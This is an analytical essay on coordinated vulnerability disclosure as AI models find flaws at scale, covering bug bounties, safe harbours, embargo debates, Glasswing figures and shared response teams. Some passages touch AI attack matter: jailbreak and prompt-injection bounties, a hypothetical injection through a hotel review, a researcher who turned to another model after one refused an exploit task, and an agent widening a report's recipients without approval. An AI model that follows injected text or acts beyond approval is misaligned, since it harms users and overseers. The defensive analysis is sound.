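The biological programmes are much stricter. The terms of OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same terms. Anthropic does not let participants disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it.

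There is a good case for keeping the working prompt secret. Publishing it would help anyone who wanted the dangerous information, and a prompt that no longer works on the newest model may still work on an older one or on a rival's. But if it works on a rival's model, the rival needs to know, and the agreement seems to prevent the finder from telling them. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's general disclosure policy, which asks finders to send separate reports to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict them.

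Suppose a researcher finds one technique that defeats the biological safeguards of OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer that offers no bounty. If both large companies have accepted her into their programmes, she can report it to each and might earn up to $85,000. The smaller developer may have the weakest safeguards of the three, but she would need permission to warn it about what she submitted. Anthropic's terms allow it to share participants' data for safety research, so it could pass on the warning, but they don't require it to. An exception for confidential reports to other affected developers would let her warn the smaller developer without making the technique public.

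The agreements also hide how often the safeguards fail. A participant could say "I found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in May" without giving attackers much help, but Anthropic's rules forbid even that without consent. The public has to rely on the company for the number of successful attacks, and the company has an interest in how that number looks.

### What a safe harbour protects

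A finder who tests a company's model may break its terms of service and, in some countries, perhaps the law on computer misuse. Longpre and colleagues' *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers for good-faith tests (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for such tests (a technical safe harbour). The technical promise matters because an automated monitor can be unable to tell a jailbreak test from abuse, and a suspended researcher cannot finish the work.

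Companies have moved towards the first promise. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that named AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. The 67% represents roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the full sample. Companies with longer and more careful policies were more likely to mention AI, so the gap does not show that AI risks persuaded companies to add the clause.

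The wording of a safe harbour clause matters as much as its presence. OpenAI's security terms explicitly extend the safe harbour to research on model issues, even though the company won't pay for them under those terms. Anthropic's general disclosure policy protects research carried out "in accordance with this Policy", but excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email, so a lawsuit over one seems unlikely, but a cautious university lawyer would want a written assurance. Anthropic also keeps the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.

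Anthropic offers something close to the technical safe harbour against account suspensions, but only to people it has accepted into its model safety bounty. They get free access to a special version of the model for authorised attacks. Everyone else has to test through an ordinary account, and in its public safe harbour the company promises only not to take legal action.

HackerOne's standard safe harbour for AI research could make these promises more uniform. Anthropic's May 2026 policy used its own wording, and the field for the standard AI version was blank in HackerOne's record of that policy. One company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company, however well it is worded. OpenAI, for example, accepts reports about MCP but requires testers to obey the terms of service of any third party involved. A researcher who wants to test how ChatGPT handles a hostile MCP server may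 therefore need to build her own server or get permission from the operator of another.

A finder needs much less protection when she studies open-weight models and downloadable libraries. She can run the component on her own computer, as Gu and colleagues did with their copies of Hugging Face apps, without touching anyone else's system. But she has nobody to pay her or fix the flaw.

### Bounties paid by someone other than the owner

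A third party can pay the finder, so an unpaid maintainer does not need a budget. The security company Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, built up huntr, a bounty platform that pays people who find vulnerabilities in open-source AI and machine-learning software. huntr tells the maintainer about a report first, and its staff can assess a serious report if the maintainer does not answer. It has usually published reports on open-source software 90 days after submission.

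huntr solves several of the problems that finders meet in open source by giving them a private route to the maintainer, some money and a publication date. It acts partly as a coordinator, although it also has a commercial interest in which software it covers. It cannot write and release a fix without the maintainer's cooperation. If the maintainer has left, attackers and users learn after 90 days about a vulnerability that nobody will fix.

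Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started a similar programme for models in 2024 under the name 0DIN. It pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and other flaws in other companies' models, and it notifies the affected developers before details come out. A finder whose jailbreak works on four chatbots can therefore report it to one buyer, much as FLARE-AI lets her fill in one form. 0DIN also pays for some of the flaws that companies put out of scope. But Mozilla has no access to another company's filters or training, so the developer still decides whether to act.

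Paying more people to look for vulnerabilities also makes more work for whoever reads the reports. A company can hire reviewers as its bounty grows, but a volunteer project usually cannot. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, cancelled its bounty after receiving a large number of poor AI-written reports. A sponsor who pays for findings in other people's software should at least pay for someone to check them before they reach a maintainer.

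### When no company owns the flaw

Many flaws that first look like one company's problem also involve another. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on a large developer's model, and a finder gets it to reveal other customers' bookings. The travel company may have given the assistant too much access, the model may have followed an instruction hidden in a hotel review, or both. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model developers but only 17% of other vendors named AI in their policies, so the company whose name is on the product is less likely to say whether it wants the report. They recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which models they use and where to report flaws in them. This would help a great deal when two companies are involved and have a contract with each other.

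Company programmes do less for shared software. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems owned by third parties, and its bounty excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a package that other software relies on. Under the bounty, Anthropic may choose to pay a finder $100 for a flaw that somebody else must repair, if Anthropic coordinates the repair. The payment is more a thank-you than an incentive, but the coordination may help far more if the finder has no contact at the other project.

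An owner's bounty also does little to protect copies of an open-weight model. Both companies pay people to attack the filters around models hosted on their own servers, but a person who runs downloaded weights can leave such filters out.

In the invented Heron case, the finder would struggle to get paid for the most urgent part of the work. Heron's developer could reasonably say that a stranger's malicious upload was outside its scope. The hub could say the same, because the upload did not exploit a fault in the hub's own software. (Hugging Face paid Gu and colleagues for flaws it could fix itself.) huntr might pay for the unsafe default in the loading library, if it accepted the library and the flaw was new. Somebody would still have to write to the cloud company about the copy in its catalogue, and find and warn the people who had already opened the file. A bounty normally pays for the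 first valid report of a flaw, however many people the finder has to warn.

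## The view that open communities should be told in public

A private report, with or without a bounty, leaves the repair to the few people allowed to read it. In 2026 a growing number of open-source maintainers began to doubt that this secrecy was worthwhile. If someone finds a flaw by asking a widely available AI model to look for one, anyone else with the same model can find it too. An attacker may already know about the flaw, and the embargo mainly keeps out volunteers who could have helped fix it.

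### The debate on the oss-security list

Stanley (2026) coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, which were receiving a flood of reports from people who search code with large language models (LLMs). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, he wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop keeping such reports under embargo.

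The next day Stanley gave three reasons for making reports public as soon as they arrive:

- His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but the people who handle private reports had too many of them. They were making mistakes that broke embargoes before a fix was ready or before distributors had enough warning.
- Developers were using public AI services to cope with the work, even on reports still under embargo. Stanley suspected that the services' operators train their models on such text, which could later help other users find the flaw.
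- In public, a much wider part of the community could help.

Colleagues who preferred the existing practice mostly disputed the second reason. Under some business licences, AI providers promise not to train models on a customer's text. New data also takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than a 90-day embargo. And searching with these models is slow and expensive, so "anyone can find it" may only mean that anyone with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. In the end, Stanley did not adopt his own proposal and decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about what they type into shared AI services.

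The first and third reasons hold even if nobody else finds the flaw, because they concern the maintainers' workload. The case for treating AI-found flaws as already public depends on how often other people find the same flaws. Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, reported that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same issue during the embargo. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux developer, said the kernel project received duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

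Neither gave any counts. ROI AI (2026), a vendor, replied that it had seen little evidence of duplicates, since none of its dozen or so reports to one major project had been called one. But a dozen reports is a small sample, and Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that many maintainers no longer answer bad AI reports. Duplicates also reveal only the people who report what they find. Still, the Linux kernel is among the most closely searched programs, and a small library for loading AI models may have far fewer people looking at it. Its maintainers have less reason to assume that a second finder exists.

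### More reports than maintainers can read

Curl's maintainers ended their bounty in January 2026. According to a summary of The New Stack's *cURL's Daniel Stenberg*, the share of accurate reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Infosecurity Magazine reports that maintainers began to receive many more reports of real vulnerabilities in the spring, around the time Anthropic gave selected organisations a stronger model through Project Glasswing. It adds that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, came to value AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes that curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all of which involved AI to some degree, and that they often included good proof of the problem. His notes for the week show that by 12 June curl had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with its next release.

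Other projects had similar trouble. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it had gone from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, who received about 20 reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer.

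Public reporting would not help all of these projects equally. Torvalds blamed duplicate reports from researchers who used the same AI tools. On a public list, researchers could check whether somebody had already reported a bug, which they cannot do on a private one. BIND, a server for the internet's domain name system (DNS), had trouble mostly with false reports. In one bounty programme described in *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) by ISC, which maintains BIND, 134 of 150 reports were wrong, 8 were valid and 8 were still under investigation. Making those reports public would let outsiders help dismiss them, but somebody who understands DNS would still have to read them. About 75% of rclone's reports contained something worth looking at, so its maintainer needs people who can write and review fixes.

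In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced a simpler approach, under which curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. He feared an avalanche when the form reopened, but he recorded only seven reports in the first week, including one confirmed vulnerability of low severity. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. It gave the maintainers a rest without making anything public, but a finder with a serious flaw had nobody at curl to tell for a month. A quiet July is also weak evidence that no attacker used that time.

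### What Linux and the DNS projects changed

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have gone further than Stanley. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, wrote the new rules that arrived with Linux 7.1. The kernel's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance that they "must treat it as public", because in the security team's experience several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It also argues for openness more generally, on the grounds that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix because it may overlook legitimate uses and can test less.

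The rule has an important exception for the reproducer, meaning the code or steps that trigger the bug. The finder should not publish it, but should say that it exists and let the maintainers ask for it privately. This may protect users less than it seems to, because an attacker could give the public report to an AI tool, and the document also says that such tools can often write reproducers.

The instructions are not entirely consistent either. One passage says the report of an AI-found bug should go to a public list, while another tells AI assistants to address the patch to the maintainers and the list, but the report and reproducer only to the maintainers. A finder who is unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security team should report it privately.

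Kernel developers still allow a short embargo for bugs that are not yet public. Once a robust fix exists, the reporter or an affected party can ask them to hold it for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare a large rollout. The time spent writing the fix does not count towards this limit.

Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, told the oss-security list that the kernel and three DNS server projects seemed to agree with Stanley. The DNS developers certainly have doubts about embargoes. In *Brace for Upgrades*, a joint presentation by developers of BIND, PowerDNS and other servers, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) warn that once an LLM has found a vulnerability, somebody else may find it too. Their slide on the subject ends with "Embargos not upheld", and they tell operators to prepare for upgrades perhaps every two weeks.

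BIND's actual rules are more cautious. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) replaces an informal limit of one security release a quarter with monthly security fixes. ISC also publishes tests that reproduce each vulnerability alongside the advisory, since people could mostly discover them with an LLM anyway. But it still develops fixes in a private repository and merges them into the public one right before release, so its developers evidently still find a few weeks of secrecy useful.

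### Probes ten minutes after a public repair

A case from August 2026 supports part of the maintainers' argument and undermines another part. A flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, could let a visitor read files outside the folder that a website was meant to share. The OCaml security team's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) states that the team received the report on 11 August, the proposed fix appeared publicly on GitHub on 14 August, and a fixed version came out on 20 August.

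Willison quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped with the release, as saying that his own website began to receive probes for this type of flaw about ten minutes after the repair became visible. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. Scanners routinely send websites similar probes, so the timing alone does not prove that somebody had read the repair.

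Madhavapeddy also ran an experiment whose result does not depend on who sent the probes. In the passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he says that his own AI agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about. They could have found it long before the public patch. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro after Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so one company's safeguards did not prevent the attack.

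This counts against a slow private release because a long embargo gives people more time to leak something by accident, and even a vague hint may be enough to reveal the flaw. The OCaml security team normally allows 90 days. A remark in a project's chat about "a problem with file paths in the web library" could expose the library's users for most of that period. The maintainers of cohttp were much faster, but their users would have been safer if the three private days had ended with a release.

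This is equally a reason not to publish a fix carelessly. For six days anyone could read the fix on GitHub, but people who install only official releases could not get it. Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable by the old standards, and the delay would have mattered less when attackers needed days to study a code change. He does not conclude that projects should publish everything at once. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a network provider blocks attacks on a website before its owner has updated the software.

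The case is also relevant to finders who ask for a security contact in a public forum, as Gu and colleagues did. If the message mentions file paths or a particular function, an agent may be able to use those details to find the vulnerability.

### Three policies and the users who update slowly

Maintainers have proposed at least three policies with different risks, though people in this debate often talk as if the choice were between embargoes and openness.

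| Policy | What outsiders can see before a fixed release | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public at once | The report, perhaps without a working attack | Anyone can help or take precautions | Attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists |
| Short embargo | Nothing, if nobody leaks it | Distributors can prepare updates together | A leak, or a second finder who attacks |
| Repair quietly, release often | At most a code change with a bland description | The fix reaches users without long coordination | Somebody recognises what the change repairs |

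Tarreau (2026) described the quiet approach on the oss-security list. He removes unneeded details from the commit message, merges the fix and issues a release. In his view, embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem while the maintainers wait. A small model would be enough for an attacker who runs it several times and helps it investigate further.

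A quiet repair can fail if it becomes visible before users can install it. In May 2026 an outsider noticed a Linux code change that fixed the embargoed vulnerability Dirty Frag, and published the vulnerability as "Copy Fail 2". jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, notes that others had seen the change before the outsider did. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, says that finding the relevant change now takes minutes and asking an LLM to explain it takes seconds. A bland description of a fix may therefore hide little, and Tarreau's policy depends much more on how quickly the fix is released.

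Private coordination can fail too. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, released fixes for two vulnerabilities that let attackers run code remotely. Willison reports that a leak in the disclosure process had allowed exploits to circulate since the night before. According to the timeline he reproduces, the company that found the first vulnerability sent its reports to PHP on 24 August, and PHP acknowledged them four weeks later. The embargo was in place during those four weeks, but nobody had started a repair.

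The main objection to rapid public disclosure is that it will harm people who cannot update quickly. A hospital may need weeks to test a new version, and a small website may have nobody to install one. ROI AI argued on the list that private reports let maintainers work to their own timetable, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer answered that keeping an embargo takes work and can delay a patch. Either can be right, depending on whether the maintainers use the embargo to fix the flaw or leave the report in a queue.

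The objection is strongest against making everything public at once, because even the most careful operator then has no update to install. Operators might switch off the affected feature, but only if the report gives enough detail to identify it and they can do without it. Secrecy before a fixed release does little to protect users who are slow to install it once it is out. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* lists all of the distribution's cohttp packages as vulnerable because they are older than the repaired version, 6.3.0. A longer embargo would have helped those users only if Debian had learned of the flaw privately and used the time to prepare its packages. The kernel's seven days are for this kind of preparation.

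ISC warned in April, a month before it announced monthly fixes, that patches at random or frequent intervals put an excessive burden on operators. ISC will no longer work out which minor release introduced each flaw, and it may not repair medium-severity flaws in older branches. An operator who used to install only the updates that mattered must now install nearly all of them. Descriptions that don't draw attention to security fixes make it harder to tell which updates are urgent, and CVE identifiers may arrive too late to help. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign one to rclone but now takes three or four weeks, so rclone's releases list "CVE-PENDING" in their changelogs.

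Some developers wondered whether projects would give up releases entirely and tell everyone to run the latest code. Tarreau thinks this would cause more problems than it solved, since a separate stable version lets developers make risky changes without exposing users to them. For users who are slow to update, a small security update to a stable version is much easier to accept than a new version of everything.

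In the invented Heron case, the finder could warn the public about the malicious file at once, as HiddenLayer did with the fake OpenAI model. The loading library's maintainers would do better to prepare the safer default in private and release it as soon as the change becomes visible. If they are too few to do that quickly, they could bring in trusted helpers, perhaps through a shared response team such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites. They could also discuss the flaw in public and accept the risk. Public discussion makes most sense when several finders have already reported the same flaw, or when people can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by refusing model files that contain commands.

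## The view that embargoes should stay and coordination be pooled

Making reports public won't necessarily help a maintainer who can't keep up with them in private, because someone still has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything, test it and release it. Defenders of embargoes therefore think communities are short of staff, and that publishing reports attracts more readers than people who can do this work. They would keep reports private until a fix is ready and give more of the work to the organisations that find flaws in bulk. They think those organisations should check their findings before reporting them, send a proposed patch with each one, and lend or pay engineers.

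*We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' open letter from June 2026, argues that companies looking for flaws should also share their findings with each other. If dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, the maintainers have to read about one flaw dozens of times. Each company that holds the details could also leak them. Some kernel developers see duplicate reports as a reason to work in public, but the letter's signatories want to sort the reports privately before anyone writes to the maintainer.

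### What AI developers promise when they find other people's flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to search other people's code for vulnerabilities, and both have published rules for disclosing what they find. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company sends it. Anthropic labels the report as AI-discovered, includes a candidate patch if its tools have produced one, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also requires a security engineer to review whatever an automated system finds. If an engineer found the flaw, a second one reviews it.

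The two companies differ most on timing. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and until then it allows 90 days.

| Situation | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Aims to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch if that comes first | No fixed date; usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent |
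| The maintainer needs longer | May allow 14 more days if the repair is making progress | No deadline to extend |
| Nobody answers | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish, or inform bodies such as CISA |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Aims for 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| A patch is out | Generally waits 30 days before giving full technical details | No stated waiting period |

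OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to repair (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Anthropic also expects more bugs but has drawn the opposite conclusion, cutting its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days. It argued on 16 November that the old norms assumed repairs at human speed and little chance that anyone else would find the same bug (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*). Google's Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

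OpenAI's rule gives volunteer maintainers less certainty than Anthropic's, though it looks kinder. A maintainer who hears from Anthropic knows the publication date, while OpenAI may publish if it decides that a maintainer has not acted with "appropriate diligence", a term its policy doesn't define.

Thirty days can still be very short, because the deadlines for different reports run at the same time. If a project can repair ten serious flaws a month and receives forty on one day, about thirty will still be unrepaired at the deadline. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace therefore matters more to a small project than the exact number of days.

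Two exceptions in Anthropic's rules would help with shared designs such as MCP. When many projects have the same fault, Anthropic aims to give all the maintainers the information they need before it publishes. It will also negotiate a timetable for flaws that require a change to a specification.

### Project Glasswing and the shrinking counts

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) puts the number of participants at about 50. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that participants found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a figure that comes from a survey of some of them. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into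 a wider programme with three levels of access, and open-source maintainers can apply for the first.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. The June figures below come from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and the later ones come from Anthropic's page.

| Stage | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
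| Reviewed by outside security firms | Not given | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | Not given | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Most of the drop in numbers happens before a maintainer hears anything. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has found, before anyone checks it. Six outside firms then reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write the report. Anthropic calls this the slowest step, and the firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates by November.

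They confirmed 94% of those. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 findings, because the programme prioritises the most serious ones. The 94% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Only 1,862 of the reported findings went through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It warns that these may include false alarms. Meanwhile, many confirmed bugs remain unreported because neither Anthropic nor the firms have had the capacity to report them.

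An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer replied, and even when a patch exists, users may not have installed it. The share of reports that led to a patch rose from 6% in June to 12% in November, and many of the rest may be too recent to have been patched.

These counts support the argument about staff because they fall wherever a person has to act. But part of the staff shortage is on the finder's side, and an embargo gives a maintainer no time to repair a flaw still waiting in Anthropic's queue.

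The November totals for reported and acknowledged findings were lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated each other. If one company with one database can make this mistake, removing duplicates across twenty companies will be hard.

#### Checking a count that is still secret

Outsiders cannot inspect findings under embargo, so Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each one in a ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from it, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. Anthropic therefore cannot rewrite a finding unnoticed after publishing its hash.

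The check works only once Anthropic reveals the finding. In June the Atlantic Council counted 27 revealed entries out of 1,611, and the security company VulnCheck noted ten findings still hidden after the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue bugs of high or critical severity. The extension is considerate to maintainers, but it suggests that a finder with thousands of open cases will struggle to meet its own deadlines.

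### Akrites, a shared response team

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with about twenty founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Rust Foundation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each member must contribute one to ten engineers and pay a fee. Membership has three tiers with different benefits.

The members' engineers support a shared security response team, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of many separate companies. The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* describes how a case should run:

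1. A report arrives with the label TLP:RED, the strictest level in a common scheme for sharing sensitive information, and only the team assigned to the case can read it.
2. The team checks the report and looks for duplicates.
3. The team and the maintainer prepare a repair, which goes into the original project on the maintainer's terms.
4. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites releases the repair itself as "maintainer of last resort".

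The last step covers packages that have nobody left to write the repair, a problem that neither an embargo nor a public report can solve. But the Linux Foundation promises such repairs only for the latest version of a package, and Akrites would need a way to publish them under the package's existing name. If the registry refused to hand over the name, users would have to find and switch to a replacement.

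Akrites also covers only critical software. In the invented Heron case, Akrites's engineers could write and test the safer default for the loading library if the library counted as critical, but they could do nothing about the malicious file or its copies.

The platform is based on VINCE, CERT/CC's case system, with language models added to detect duplicates and draft patches. In August Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. A good filter would spare maintainers those duplicates. He expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September, after a security audit. There seems to have been no announcement since then that it has opened, so it is too early to say whether maintainers find it useful.

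Pooling also works less well if there are several pools. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) counts at least five new projects and coalitions announced within about two months. Akrites is supposed to be the common hub that receives the others' findings. If some don't send their findings, a maintainer could get reports of the same bug from three coalitions, even if each removes its own duplicates.

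### Gold Eagle and the CVE programme

The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it and that companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that when Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained which agency would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA and the Treasury have since released the Gold Eagle software. It takes in AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A report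 that meets the requirements then becomes a case in VINCE.

So far, Gold Eagle is mainly an intake point for the existing process. That is useful, but well short of the White House's promise to patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* considered the promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

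Companies also need to know how the law treats the information they share. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues they should consider. When Gold Eagle started, the main US legal protections for sharing this kind of information were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A company should check whether Congress has renewed them before sharing details of an unrepaired flaw.

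CISA would also like AI companies to play a larger part in the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the agency's vulnerability coordination branch, told a conference in April that they "should be better represented". Johannes Kaspar Clos of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said he would welcome them as numbering authorities. OpenAI's policy is already to assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, though generally not to flaws on its own servers. The CVE Program's six-month pilot would also let AI companies assign identifiers to flaws in other people's products.

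This could shorten long waits for identifiers, such as rclone's, but it would not fix any vulnerabilities. It would also let a company issue official identifiers for some of the vulnerabilities its model finds, when the company advertises how many it finds. That is a good reason to keep the pilot's rule that the supplier must be told first. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a planned amendment to a US defence bill that would place the programme inside CISA by law, with a 15-member board to set its policy.

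### Who decides what each recipient learns

An AI system that can find a flaw in minutes could also send the details to everyone it identifies as affected. In the Red Hat essay *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process driven by people and trust.

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) turns a similar idea into rules that software can enforce. PHP2Shell refers to research on the PHP vulnerabilities from October, which attackers were trying to exploit before the official disclosure. In the proposed system, an AI may summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft a repair, but only an identified person can authorise a disclosure. Each authorisation covers one version of the evidence, one text and one list of recipients, and it expires. If the evidence, text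 or recipients change, the software blocks the message until somebody approves the new version.

Suppose an engineer approves a private report to the two maintainers of a model-loading library. An AI agent then notices that a cloud company also uses the library and adds the company to the recipients. The agent may well be right that the company should be told, but the engineer approved sending the report only to the two maintainers, so the agent needs the engineer's approval before sending it to anyone else.

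The required evidence depends on the action. A private report needs credible observations and one responsible reviewer, while a public advisory can require stronger tests and several signatures. In an urgent case, the person on call can approve a warning that leaves out the dangerous details. For the strictest tests, an independent organisation tries the attack on different builds of the software and applies the formula

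D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F

V means that the attack works on the vulnerable build, N means that the same signal appears in a harmless comparison, and F means that it appears on the repaired build. The test succeeds (D) only if V is true and both N and F are false. A program that crashes on every input would fail the test, because the harmless comparison would crash too.

Syed and Khan tested their software on 675 invented requests. It accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 that contained a deliberate fault. When they switched off one safeguard at a time, between 25 and 75 faulty requests got through. Since they wrote both the rules and the requests, the test shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules would help a real project. The PHP developers did not use the system, and Syed and Khan don't claim that it would have prevented the early attacks. The system also cannot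 stop people from leaking details they were entitled to receive.

Requiring a person's approval also has a drawback, because human review is already the slowest step in Anthropic's process. Somebody who has to approve 400 messages a day will soon approve them without reading them. It would make sense for that person to spend most of their time on decisions to add recipients or publish, where mistakes are hard to undo.

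### Early access, leaks and unrequested reports

Critics of pooled coordination worry that members will protect themselves while everyone else remains exposed. Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, gives its members early protection by design. Members pool the vulnerabilities they find, Chainguard patches them privately, and members can install the patched versions before disclosure. A bank in the coalition may therefore be running a patched version of a library while a hospital outside it doesn't know the library has a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July.

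Linux distributors get early access too, but they pass the repair on to the public, whereas a bank that patches its own servers does not. Private repairs can also reveal the vulnerability, because anyone who compares a member's version with the public one can see what changed, much as an outsider recognised the repair for Dirty Frag. Athena has more than two dozen members, so this could happen in many places.

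Akrites intends its fixes for everyone and restricts each case to the team assigned to it. Because its members pay for different levels of benefits, it would be wise to state publicly that no level includes early knowledge of flaws.

Glasswing raised a related problem because its partners had signed confidentiality terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic changed the terms in May, so partners can now share what they find with other companies, governments and the public. Finders have an advantage even without a coalition. Under OpenAI's policy, staff are to check whether the company itself uses the affected software. This is sensible, but it lets OpenAI protect itself before the maintainer's other users hear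 about the flaw.

A clearinghouse is also an obvious target for attackers. The Akrites letter describes an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package as "in effect, a weapon", and the platform would hold many such flaws. FLARE-AI stores no reports, but a pool that did the same could not detect duplicates, which is one of its main purposes. Exchanging hashes like Anthropic's would not solve the problem, because two companies that describe the same bug in different words get different hashes.

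The danger of a leak already exists to some extent, since Anthropic and its outside firms hold large numbers of confirmed flaws that nobody has repaired. A pool would reduce that danger only if members sent in their findings early and stopped keeping full copies of their own, because otherwise it would add another place where the findings could leak.

Finally, most maintainers never asked anyone to search their code. The Atlantic Council wants AI companies not to use open-source projects to test their models or win business. Anthropic now offers one service, the OSS Scanner, that maintainers must request. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), it sends AI-written reports without human review. These carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates the finding, and a project can pause them at any time.

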